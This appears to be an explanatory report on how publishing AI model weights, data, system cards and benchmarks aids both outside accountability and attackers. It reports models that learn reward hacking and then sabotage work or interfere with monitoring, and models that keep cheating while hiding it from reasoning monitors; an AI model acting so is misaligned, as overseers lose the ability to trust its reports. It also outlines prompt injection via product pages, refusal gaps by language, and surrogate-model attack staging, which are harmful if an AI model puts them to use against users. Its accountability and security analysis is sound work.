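# How open publication about AI models serves both accountability and attackers

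## What is published about AI models and who reads it

A large language model is a program that produces text, and its behaviour comes mostly from training on a very large body of examples. The companies, universities and public institutes that build these models nearly always publish some test results and an account of the risks, and sometimes also release the model itself or the data and code behind it. Outsiders use this material to build on a model and to check its developer's claims. Attackers can use parts of it to find out what a model can do and where its defences are weak. How much a publication helps either group depends a good deal on what kind it is.

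### The kinds of publication

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which determine how it behaves. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own hardware, examine it, and change it by training it further (fine-tuning). Nobody can tell how a model will behave just by reading its weights, so even people who have them learn about it mainly by running it and measuring its outputs.

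Training data is the text and other material that a model learns from. In *Can Open Be Too Open?*, a review from ETH Zurich, Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) call data open when the developer publishes all or most of it for every stage of training, from the bulk text used at the start to the graded answers used at the end to shape how the model responds. Some developers release only a list of web addresses. Zingg and colleagues accept such a list if an outsider could largely rebuild the collection from it, but rate it as weaker because pages change and disappear. A reader of the data can find out which languages and subjects it has little of, whether it includes private or copyrighted text, and whether it contains the questions from a well-known test.

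The training code, or pipeline, includes the code for filtering the data, training and evaluating the model, and serving the finished version. Some developers also publish their settings, logs and intermediate snapshots of the weights, but there is no agreed list of what an open pipeline must contain. Readers can learn from the code how the developer built the model and what the developer tried to keep out of it.

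A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and its use is comparison. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has one that consists of 1,829 software flaws already known to the public. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of them, against 81.3% for the company's Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. A security team reads those figures as a measure of how much help it could get in repairing its own code. The same figures also indicate how much help an intruder could get, which is one reason why Anthropic reserves direct access to Mythos for vetted organisations and sells the same underlying model to everyone else, under the name Fable, with stricter safeguards. (A safeguard is any measure meant to stop harmful use, such as trained refusals,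 filters on inputs and outputs, or account monitoring.)

A model card is a document that comes with a model and states its intended uses, test results and limitations. Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in a 2019 paper, and it has since become routine, though developers fill it in unevenly. *MetaGAI* (2026), a study of automatic card-writing, cites an earlier analysis of many cards in which the evaluation and limitation sections were often missing or incomplete. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports that across 100 model cards, technical categories of information appeared more than 90% of the time, while safety-critical categories often appeared less than half the time.

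A system card is longer and has a wider subject. It describes a deployed system, including the model and the filters, tools and interface around it, and reports the system's capabilities, risks, tests and safeguards. Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025) found in *Blueprints of Trust* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta publish system cards, and that Microsoft publishes similar documents called "transparency notes". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages, with chapters on subjects including biological and chemical risk, cyberattack, refusals and honesty. Its account of the training data takes up about half a page. It lists the sources as the public web, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, but gives almost no information about their proportions.

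Technical blogs are the shortest and most widely read of these publications. In its launch post for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic summarised its tests for misaligned behaviour in a few sentences and referred readers to the system card for the rest. Such posts can still include operational detail. According to Help Net Security, the company said at the launch of Fable 5.2 that separate classifiers screen requests and block most biology research and high-risk security work, that an older model answers the blocked requests, and that there were about 55% fewer blocks than with the previous version. A biologist choosing a product needs this information, but it also gives attackers a rough outline of the defence.

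### Levels of openness

Weights, data and pipeline can each be open or closed, which gives eight combinations. Zingg and colleagues group them into six levels and list example models for each as of October 2026. The table shows one model from each level.

| Level | Weights | Data | Pipeline | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | closed | closed | closed | Claude Fable (Anthropic) |
| Closed weights, something else open | closed | one or both open | one or both open | no notable example |
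| Open weights only | open | closed | closed | DeepSeek V4 |
| Open weights and data | open | open | closed | Jupiter-N-120B (Locai Labs, UK) |
| Open weights and pipeline | open | closed | open | ALIA (Spain) |
| Fully transparent | open | open | open | Apertus 1.5 (Switzerland) |

The boundaries are less sharp than they look in a table. Locai Labs released all the data from its own stage of training, but it started from another company's model, whose original training data is only partly public. Fully transparent models often learn partly from text generated by other models, which may be closed. For example, the last stage of Apertus's training uses model-generated answers that another language model helped to score.

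Calling an AI model "open-weight" means only that anyone can download, run and change its weights. People often use the term interchangeably with "open source", but the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires considerably more in its Open Source AI Definition. Anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. To make that possible, the developer must supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. When volunteers tested existing models against the definition, Pythia and OLMo passed, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because they lacked required components or because of their licences, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*.

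The definition allows a developer to withhold data that it cannot lawfully share, such as medical records, provided that it describes them in detail. Zingg and colleagues consider this too loose for their category of open data, so a model could count as open source without being fully transparent. Conversely, StarCoder2, a model for writing code, is on their fully transparent list, but the Open Source Initiative says it would probably meet the definition only if its licence changed. Journalists tend to use these terms more loosely than either group. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes the Chinese model Kimi as both open-weight and open source, whereas the ETH Zurich list classifies the Kimi K2 family as having closed data and a closed pipeline.

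People who build on a model without access to its data and code inherit the original developer's choices and have no good way to examine them. Those choices spread far because downloads are concentrated. Hugging Face, the main public library of models, holds more than two million, and about 200 of them account for nearly half of all downloads, according to the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026).

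### The readers

Users are the largest group, and they include both a person using a chatbot and a bank buying a system for its staff. Sidhpurwala and colleagues describe how the bank uses a system card. The statement of intended use shows which applications the developer rules out and where the bank would take on extra liability. The test results help the bank decide how closely people must check the output, and the list of known weaknesses helps it decide where to add its own controls. Its lawyers and procurement staff want to know where the training data came from and whether the developer had a right to it. Investors and insurers have similar questions.

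Outside researchers read what AI companies publish to test and dispute their claims. In the newsletter article *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz went through Anthropic's system card for the 5.2 models chapter by chapter and disputed one of its conclusions. Anthropic had judged that the model did not double the pace of the company's AI research, a threshold in its safety policy. Mowshowitz pointed out that Anthropic's best estimate of the speed-up was 1.88 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28, so a doubling could not be ruled out. He could make this objection only because Anthropic had published the interval along with its conclusion.

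Regulators look for evidence that a developer has complied with the law. If the training pipeline is open, they can check the training process against the European Union's AI Act, or examine how carefully the developer removed hazardous data. For a closed model, they have the system card and whatever access they can negotiate or compel. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely shows the exact test conditions or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result.

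Rival developers read what others publish for their own advantage, often in routine ways. In its system card, Anthropic takes most of its figures for competitors' models from those competitors' publications or from public leaderboards. When a model's weights are open, rivals can also train it further, as the makers of the Bulgarian model BgGPT did with Google's Gemma 2.

Attackers read the same documents for reconnaissance, gathering information about a target before acting. They fall into two groups with different aims. One group wants harmful output from the model, such as instructions for making a weapon. These attackers are users of the model trying to get past its safeguards, and their eventual victims may never have used it. The other group attacks a system that uses a model and, through it, the people who rely on that system. Zingg and colleagues give the example of a seller who hides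 instructions on a product page so that customers' automated shopping assistants buy a more expensive item. The customer, who has asked for nothing harmful, loses money.

The taxonomy of attacks that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2025 also lists misuse separately from the various forms of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in what a model reads. According to the OECD's summary, the taxonomy also sorts attackers by their goals, their access and their knowledge of how the model learned. Some attackers seek knowledge of a closed model by sending it large numbers of queries in order to reconstruct it. NIST (2025) notes that this is often a step towards other attacks, because stronger ones become possible once the weights and architecture are known.

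Different attackers benefit from different publications. People who want harmful output gain most from open weights, which they can run on their own machines without filters or account monitoring, and from any record of what the model refuses. For people who target a shopping assistant or an office system, it is more useful to know which model the system runs on, what outside material it reads and what it has permission to do. These details are more likely to appear in a system card or a technical blog.

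### Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptographers had to decide what to keep secret long before AI developers did. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. The second was that a cipher must not depend on secrecy and must do no harm if it falls into enemy hands. Kerckhoffs's principle, as now stated, is that a system should stay secure when everything about it except the key is public. The American mathematician Claude Shannon advised designers to assume that the enemy knows the system.

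One reason to make a design public and keep only the keys secret is that any secret may leak, so it is better to depend on secrets that are easy to replace. An army can issue new keys quickly, but it cannot quickly redesign its cipher and distribute it to every unit. Another reason is that public designs attract critics, who find flaws the designers missed. Security through obscurity is the opposite policy of relying on attackers not knowing how a defence works. Few engineers object to concealment as an extra layer, but they do object to a defence that fails once the concealment fails.

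Parts of an AI system fit the principle well. Passwords and encryption keys protect unreleased weights as they protect anything else. It is harder to say what the key would be in a trained refusal, which has no component that a developer can replace after a leak. The refusal also works only most of the time, and more often on some subjects than on others. A list of where it fails is therefore useful to an attacker even if the training method was never secret.

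### An invented example

Suppose a developer sends its model 100 harmful requests on each of three subjects in each of three languages, and publishes the percentage the model refused. The model, the languages and all the figures are made up.

| Subject | Language A (much training text) | Language B | Language C (little training text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 99 | 98 | 91 |
| Fraud | 97 | 95 | 72 |
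| Illegal drugs | 96 | 94 | 88 |

A regulator in a country where people speak Language C sees that the model answers 28 of 100 fraud requests in that language but only 3 of 100 in Language A. The average refusal rate over all nine cells is about 92%, which is high enough to hide the problem. The regulator can now ask the developer to explain the difference and say when it will be fixed, and can check the same cell when the next version comes out.

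A rival developer compares the table with its own results. If its model has the same gap, it knows where to spend money on further safety training. Zingg and colleagues cite evidence that such training in several languages reduces the problem. The developer may equally conclude that the market tolerates 72% and do nothing.

An attacker who wants help with fraud can use the table to find the language in which the model refuses least often. If every request in a given language had the same chance of success, the attacker would need about 33 attempts on average to get one answer in Language A, and between three and four in Language C. The table is of little use to an attacker who hides instructions on a product page, because an instruction to buy the more expensive item does not look like a request about weapons, fraud or drugs.

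The developer could publish only the 92% average. The attacker would then have to rebuild the table by experiment, and account monitoring might detect the several hundred harmful requests, though an open-weight model could be tested without monitoring. The regulator would lose the table too. Anthropic did something close to this in its September 2026 system card. It tested harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages and reported the share of harmless responses as one overall figure for each setting. Fable 5.1 scored 94.67% through the programming interface without added instructions and 99.53% on Anthropic's consumer site. Anthropic named the subject behind most of the decline since its previous model, but gave no breakdown by language for that test, so a Hindi or Korean speaker cannot tell whether the model refuses as reliably in their language as in English.

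## How publication speeds research and makes developers answerable

### From model cards to safety reports

In 2019, Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the model card, a page or two that developers would publish with each model. Their paper, *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, asked above all for separate accuracy figures for different groups of people, the kind of breakdown that Anthropic left out of its refusal results. One worked example listed a smile detector's errors by age and gender. Google, in its *AI responsibility 2024 update*, compared the cards to nutrition labels and said that the rest of the industry had adopted them too.

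*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) compared eight release documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and found that developers now use them to justify a release as well as to describe a model. In the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI described harmful outputs and its measures against them, and acknowledged that those measures were limited and in some cases brittle. OpenAI later rated GPT-4o's risk in several categories and gave the whole model the highest of those ratings, a "medium" for persuasion. In its 124-page card for Claude 4, Anthropic said it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and had therefore released the model with stricter protections. Meta's report on Muse Spark gives the risk before and after safeguards, so readers can distinguish what the model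 can do from what the finished product lets users do.

Google published two documents for Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026. The 14-page model card covers topics such as training hardware, intended uses, benchmark scores and limitations. The 217-page *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives, for each main type of misuse, a threat model (an account of who might do harm and how), an assessment against a capability level that Google set in advance, and a section on tests by outsiders. It also covers how well the safeguards withstand deliberate attack, whether the model could escape human control, and how often it cheats on tasks. Google could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, was approaching the levels at which it would significantly help with major cyberattacks or with severe biological harm.

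Samadi judges such a document by whether an outsider can follow the reasoning from a measurement to the decision to release. To make that possible, it must include the test conditions, the threshold, the safeguard and the remaining risk. OpenAI's card for its o1 model does one part of this well. In it, the company warned that its tests gave only a lower bound on the risk, since more prompting or further training might bring out more capability, and that the version it tested differed slightly from the one on sale.

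### From a claim to a consequence

A published claim can have consequences for its developer if an outsider can test it, or compare it with other information, and makes any discrepancy public. Someone with power over the developer must also act on the discrepancy for this to happen. That may be a customer, an investor, a regulator, a court or sometimes the developer's own management.

Google signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of public promises about how companies would develop their most capable models, at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 and published a document on the model's risks weeks later. Kahn and Nolan reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (2025) that an AI governance expert called the document "meager" and "worrisome". *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, by the campaign group PauseAI,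 argued that the release had broken Google's promises to governments and the public. PauseAI has no power over Google, and the commitments were voluntary. Eighteen months later, Google's reporting on Gemini 4 was much fuller. Google attributed this to the rapid advance of AI capabilities, and outsiders cannot tell whether the criticism also played a part.

It was easy to catch Google out on that occasion because doing so only required comparing a promise with two dates. Many claims are too vague to contradict. Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* singles out the model card's statement that the results of red teaming, in which testers deliberately attack the model, "satisfied required launch thresholds". Readers cannot dispute this without seeing the thresholds and the results.

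Developers can also rewrite a commitment before anyone holds them to it. The Future of Life Institute, an American think tank, published a new edition of its AI Safety Index in July 2026. According to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), the evaluators found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta were "moving the goalposts" by weakening earlier commitments. Outsiders could notice this only because the earlier versions had been public, but a company that has weakened its policy can do what the earlier version ruled out without breaching the current one.

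Testing a claim about a model's behaviour is harder than comparing documents. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), an account of Stanford University's annual AI Index, reports that the most common way to release the models the Index tracked in 2025 was through a programming interface, which limits what a user can do. It also reports that developers rarely shared the training code. A model's output also varies with the wording of a request and earlier messages in the conversation. An outsider who hears of a failure may therefore be unable to reproduce it, and the developer can treat it as an isolated accident.

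Publication makes developers answerable only if someone reads the documents. Mowshowitz went through Google's safety report in detail but told readers that most of them did not need to. A long report may contain a damaging figure that few people notice, although its length also gives a determined critic more material.

Developers often do not respond to public criticism. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies for the July 2026 safety index, using public data and the companies' survey answers. No company scored above a C+. Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek did not reply to the survey, and Mistral, which came last, told a news agency that the framework did not suit its approach to developing models. The institute behind the index cannot fine anyone, so its grades matter only if buyers or lawmakers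 use them.

### Faults that outsiders found in open material

Two well-known cases went further, and in both the developer changed what it had published. The first involved LAION-5B, a training dataset that the German non-profit LAION released in 2022 as a list of more than five billion web links to captioned images. The makers of the image generator Stable Diffusion trained it on part of the list. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding 3,226 entries suspected of linking to images of child sexual abuse, and outside organisations confirmed more than 1,000 of them. Thiel had used safety scores that came with the dataset to pick out suspicious entries, then checked them against digital fingerprints of known abuse images. LAION took the dataset offline and in August 2024 issued a new version without 2,236 of the links.

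LAION's correction did not affect copies of the images that other people had already made, or models already trained on them. But because the dataset was public, Thiel could search it without anyone's permission. No outsider could have done so if a company had collected the same images for a private dataset.

Zingg and colleagues point out that anyone can search an open dataset for private or copyrighted material, while it is harder to prove that a closed model learned from such material. This difference gives developers a reason to keep their data closed. Zingg and colleagues add that legal uncertainty has already led developers to share less training data. Even a slightly higher risk of detection may make developers who publish behave better, as some people argue, but developers can also avoid detection by publishing nothing.

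In the other case, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began in May 2025 to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions on the social network X. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before the user's message, and then began to publish Grok's system prompts. In July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praise of Hitler. Readers of the published prompts found a newly added line instructing Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and xAI deleted it.

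xAI's own explanation a few days later was different. It blamed an update to other code, which had brought back old instructions, among them one to be blunt and not to fear offending people who are politically correct. Outsiders had identified the right kind of cause within a short time. But they could not know which instructions the model had actually received, and for that they had to rely on xAI. xAI's *Grok 4 model card* (2025), published that August, includes a section on further transparency commitments.

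A system prompt is short and in plain language, and the developer can change it in minutes, so a reader who spots a bad line can get it fixed quickly. Few other parts of an AI system are as easy to inspect or fix. An attacker can read the same text to learn how the developer has told the model to behave.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Cases like these come to light one at a time, and only when somebody decides to look. Researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT have tried to measure openness across the industry with the Foundation Model Transparency Index, first published in 2023. A foundation model is a large model on which many products are built. For the latest edition (*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*), Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) contacted 23 companies and scored 13 of them on 100 indicators.

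Of these indicators, 34 concern what goes into a model, including its data, data labelers' pay, and the energy used in training. Another 30 concern the model itself and its release, such as whether outsiders have the code and prompts to repeat the company's tests. The remaining 36 concern use after release, such as how often the company enforces its usage rules and whether it promises not to sue researchers who test the model in good faith. Companies can report their own practices. If they don't, the Index team gathers the information itself, and in 2025 it used an AI agent to help find material it had missed.

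| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

IBM's 95 is the highest score in the Index's history. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs averaged 78, and a middle group of Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36. Mistral, Midjourney and xAI averaged 15, and xAI scored only 14 even though it had begun publishing Grok's prompts. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists the models behind the scores, including OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 and Grok 3. Companies have since replaced these models, so the 2025 scores may not reflect current practice.

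The fall from 58 to 41 overstates the change in behaviour. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team replaced many of the indicators, made several harder to satisfy, and added companies that had never taken part, two of which, xAI and Midjourney, came last. Some companies did disclose less, however. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions of its training, but in 2025 it did not. Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37, while Amazon, Anthropic and Google, which faced the same new indicators, each fell by less than ten.

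The Index also provides some of the best evidence that outside scrutiny can change what companies publish. After the low scores of 2023, the team asked companies to submit reports for the 2024 edition, and 14 did. On average, each disclosed new information on 16.6 of the 100 indicators, and some set up internal procedures for doing so. The effect weakened in 2025, when only 30% of the companies the team contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74%. Anthropic and Mistral had prepared their own reports in 2024 but left the researchers to compile them in 2025.

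Whether a company released its model weights was a poor predictor of how much else it disclosed. The five developers with open weights scored higher on average than the eight with closed weights, but three of the five, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged only 30. A company's customers seem to matter more. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses were much more transparent than the rest, and they earned around five times as many points for disclosures about the inputs to their models. Wan and colleagues attribute the differences to how much each company prioritizes transparency. Another plausible reason is that business customers ask for this information before they sign a contract, which consumers rarely do.

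A company can earn points on some indicators by publishing information that could help an attacker, such as its system prompt, its defences against hostile inputs and its measures against theft of the weights. A perfect score is therefore a doubtful goal for a company with dangerous capabilities to protect. But security explains little of why companies fall short of one. Companies disclosed least about their training data, computing resources, and the use and effects of their models after release. An attacker would gain almost nothing from knowing how much water a training run used or how many people in each country use a chatbot.

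The Index scores companies on what they disclose, not on the quality of their practices, so a company can earn a point for honestly describing a bad practice. That description is useful to a regulator, but the point should not reassure a customer. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) notes that a system can perform well with little transparency, or poorly with a lot of it.

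### Companies as judges of their own models

The main objection to relying on these documents is that the company being judged writes them. It chooses the tests, decides which earlier model to compare with, and words the conclusion. Mowshowitz found that Google compared Gemini 4 Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and with Gemini 3.1 Pro on others, in a way that always put the new model ahead. The clearest example was sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. Mowshowitz could see the pattern because Google had named the models it used for comparison, but Google had not given enough detail for readers to interpret some of the scores.

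Several recent studies have tried to measure how much is missing from AI documentation. The *AI Transparency Atlas* checked whether model cards mention a subject at all, and found that many do not mention safety. Sidhpurwala and colleagues report incomplete documentation for more than half of the repositories on Hugging Face, most of which do not belong to large companies. Wan and colleagues examined whether outsiders could check the results, which is a more demanding standard. They found that companies usually publish their evaluations of capabilities and risks, but often with too little detail for anyone to repeat them. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers cannot tell whether a high score reflects ability or memorized answers.

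These results suggest that counting headings overstates how complete documentation is, since a company can cover every expected subject and still withhold what a critic would need. Samadi's reading of the eight release documents supports this, though it is one reader's qualitative study and produces no scores. Samadi found that the weaker documents offered polished conclusions without the decision rule or test conditions behind them. A summary rating causes a similar problem, because readers may remember that GPT-4o was "medium" risk and forget what OpenAI tested. Samadi also warns that a very comprehensive report can make readers confident before they understand its limits.

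Companies can partly justify leaving material out, because some of it, such as the exact questions in a test of biological knowledge, would be dangerous or would spoil the test if everyone could read it. Brundage and colleagues accept that many details are rightly confidential, but they want independent auditors to examine the confidential record so that the public doesn't have to trust companies that are "checking their own homework".

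Critics can use even a report that a developer writes about itself, as Mowshowitz did with Anthropic's confidence interval. They can also notice what a developer leaves out. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) observed that Anthropic's public roadmap of safety goals contained no goal for alignment, the problem of making a model pursue what its developers intend. Anthropic describes the roadmap as covering only some of its highest priorities, so the omission does not prove neglect, but outsiders can ask the company why alignment is missing.

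### Research on shared models

Publication also saves researchers from building everything themselves. Google released BERT, a model for analysing text, in 2018, and Sidhpurwala and colleagues report that people still download it tens of millions of times a month. They also found that the number of models on Hugging Face had doubled about every ten months since mid-2023. Much of the underlying software is shared too. PyTorch and TensorFlow, free toolkits that began at Meta and Google, let a small team assemble a working system from existing parts. Download counts are a crude measure of progress because automated systems fetch the same file repeatedly, but they do show that many people depend on work somebody else published.

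Open publication helps safety research mainly by letting outsiders experiment on the training process itself. In 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well in training without doing the task properly. They trained a model on the company's own coding tasks and found that learning to cheat on them made it behave badly in unrelated situations, such as by sabotaging work and cooperating with malicious people. Researchers call this spread of bad behaviour emergent misalignment. Outsiders had neither the model nor the tasks, so they could not repeat the experiment directly.

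In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Black and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute used open models, training tasks and software to rebuild an earlier experiment on whether models that learn to cheat in training also misbehave more widely. A later post, *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, identifies the models as versions of Olmo-3 and GPT-OSS and the tasks as programming-contest problems. The models consistently learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. It was serious on some tests, such as those for interfering with monitoring, and slight on others.

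This is a partial replication, and its meaning is uncertain. Anthropic's result may depend on its particular model or tasks, or the open models may differ in some way that matters. Nobody outside Anthropic can run the original experiment to find out which explanation is right. The open version also produced a new result. Black and colleagues added a KL penalty, a common training term that discourages a model from drifting far from its earlier behaviour. The model still learned to cheat, but its written reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem. Because the experiment's parts are public, other researchers can now test this result on the same models. Closed developers can look for the same effect in their own training.

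Tools can also move from open models to closed products. A probe is a small program that reads a model's internal activity and looks for signs of trouble. Because probes need access to a model's internals, academics have mostly studied them on models whose weights they could download. According to Mowshowitz, Google now includes probes among the safeguards that run while people use Gemini 4. This does not prove that Google took its design from academic work, but open models made it possible for people outside the company to study this kind of safeguard.

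### Google's training mistake

Google has reported a close parallel to Black and colleagues' result on misleading reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally penalized the model for shortcuts that appeared in its written reasoning. Developers read that reasoning, or have another model read it, to catch cheating. If training punishes a model for mentioning a shortcut, the model may stop mentioning shortcuts but keep taking them.

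Cheng quotes measurements from Google's safety report showing that, over the course of training, features associated with cheating rose by 26% in the model's solutions, while words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in its reasoning. The share of cheats that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of cheats rose in line with the features, then for every 100 cheats at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, about 46 of them unmentioned. Someone relying on the written reasoning would have seen slightly fewer cheats and concluded that the model was improving.

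Google also had a comparable run in which the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account. In that run, the model mentioned cheating about as often at the end as at the start, which supports the view that the penalty had caused the model to stop mentioning it. The evidence comes from a small run that was not part of any product, so the size of the effect in a large model is unknown. The general danger was already known, since OpenAI had published a similar finding in March 2025, which Landymore described in *OpenAI Scientists' Efforts to Make an AI Lie and Cheat Less Backfired*. Google added that a developer can run into the problem by accident, and measured the effect.

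Google's disclosure of its training mistake lets rivals check their own training for the same error, and it gives attackers little help against Gemini. Google considers monitoring a model's written reasoning one of its most effective techniques. It says in the safety report that it avoids training directly against its monitors, and it urges other companies to keep their models' reasoning readable. The disclosure did Google little harm because no customer had used the model. No outsider could have discovered the mistake, and a company with a more embarrassing one could have kept quiet.

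Sometimes a developer cannot disclose what a model can do because nobody has yet devised the right test. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro is better than any other current model at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, which makes that reasoning a less reliable way to monitor it. People learned this only after the model's release because the benchmark that measures this ability did not exist at the time.

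## How attackers use published material

Attackers have the same access to model cards, code and research papers as everybody else. The most detailed public account of what they could do with these is *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. ATLAS is the equivalent of ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of ordinary cyberattacks, which security teams use as a common vocabulary. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that Microsoft, the security company CrowdStrike and several large banks helped to expand ATLAS, and that MITRE now updates it every month.

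### From reconnaissance to a prepared attack

MITRE groups attackers' techniques by purpose into 16 categories, which it calls tactics. Three tactics cover most of the preparation for an attack: reconnaissance, resource development and attack staging, beginning with reconnaissance. During resource development, the attacker obtains what the attack needs, such as accounts, computing power, data or a model. During attack staging, the attacker adapts the attack to the target, often by rehearsing on a surrogate model, a stand-in for a target that the attacker cannot inspect.

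Attackers use what they learn at each stage to narrow their choices at the next. Suppose a bank uses AI to flag suspicious payments, and its engineers have written in a blog post that they adapted a well-known open-weight model. A fraudster who reads the post knows which model to download. The more closely the download resembles the bank's system, the more the fraudster can learn by practising on it, and the fewer attempts they need to make on the real system, where somebody might notice. MITRE recommends limiting how many requests a user can send to an AI service, but warns that this may not stop an attacker who works on an offline model.

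Most of the published material in this report falls under five entries in the catalogue. The table shows how MITRE rated the evidence for each entry in the July 2026 data.

| Entry | Label | What an attacker could learn | Decision it informs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journals and conference proceedings | Feasible | How a method works, in enough detail to repeat it | Whether to rebuild the method |
| Preprints (papers posted before peer review) | Demonstrated | What the target's researchers are working on now | Which kind of model to expect |
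| Technical blogs | Feasible | Which software the target uses, and for what | How to tailor the attack |
| Published vulnerability research | Demonstrated | Known weaknesses of that class of model | Whether to reuse an attack or develop one |
| Public AI artifacts (data, code, settings, weights) | Realized | What the target runs, or something close to it | What to use as a surrogate |

### What the labels mean

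MITRE's *Updates* (2025) introduced three labels for attack techniques. A technique is "Feasible" if it has worked in a research or academic setting, "Demonstrated" if it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI system, and "Realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident.

A technique can get the top label after a single incident, so the labels don't show how often attackers use it, how often it succeeds, or whether they needed the publication. Filtering the catalogue by label would therefore be misleading for published documents, though Cunningham and Dotter recommend it for separating emerging threats from mature ones.

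An attacker learns the same thing from a paper wherever it appears, and the difference between journals and preprints seems to come from how MITRE files its case studies. In one exercise, researchers found a useful paper on a preprint server, and MITRE filed this under preprints. In another, the same team searched for research papers on its subject. MITRE's references for that exercise include a conference paper, but it filed the search under a general heading that covers journals, preprints and blogs.

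The "Realized" label for public artifacts also looks stronger than the evidence behind it. MITRE divides that entry into datasets, models and configuration files for AI agents, and rates all three only "Demonstrated". Among the first 46 case studies, the only real incident MITRE links to the entry is a 2020 security lapse at Clearview AI, a facial recognition company. A misconfigured private code repository, which Clearview had never meant to publish, let anyone register an account, and a security researcher did. MITRE says attackers could have downloaded training data and studied the code, but it does not report that any did.

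### Cases in which public documents mattered

MITRE classifies each case study as either an incident, meaning a real attack, or an exercise by researchers. Published documents clearly helped in at least six of the early case studies, and all six are exercises.

In 2020, researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks tried to evade a detector of malware communicating with its operators. They built a stand-in for the detector using a design from a published paper and trained it on about 60 million records of web traffic. It caught about 99% of the malicious records. They then altered malicious traffic until the detector classed it as harmless. A group at Berkeley used published papers to work out which training data and model designs commercial translation services used. They trained an imitation on translations collected from the services' public websites. Inputs designed to mislead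 the imitation also misled Google Translate and Systran, which changed words, produced vulgar text or left out sentences.

Published documents contributed most in the case of GPT-2. In 2019 OpenAI published a description of this language model and released a smaller version, but held back the full model because it feared misuse. Researchers at Brown University used the description to reconstruct the training data, adapted the code of a similar public model, and trained their own version on computers available to them as academics. Their version performed about as well as GPT-2 on most datasets, and they finished it before OpenAI released the full model.

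In other cases, researchers used published material only as a starting point. The security firm Skylight Cyber read public talks and patents about Cylance's AI malware detector, but learned the details it needed from the product's logs. Kaspersky's researchers read published work on fooling image-recognition models and attacking antivirus products, then took apart the component that runs on a customer's computer to learn how their target worked.

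These exercises probably exaggerate how much attackers gain from documents. In three of the six, including Kaspersky's, a company's staff attacked its own product, so they could judge better than an outsider which public papers were relevant. Researchers also routinely read papers and write down what they have read.

More recent exercises concern AI agents, which can read messages and use other software on someone's behalf. Ordinary product pages may be more useful to people attacking these agents than research papers are. In one exercise, researchers learned from a software company's public information how AI could read and answer requests in its customer-support product. They then used a search engine to find organisations with a public support page, through which they could send instructions to the AI. In another, the security company Zenity built a customer-service agent modelled on a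 real one and emailed it to find out which data and tools it could use, so leaving those details out of a system card would not have kept them secret.

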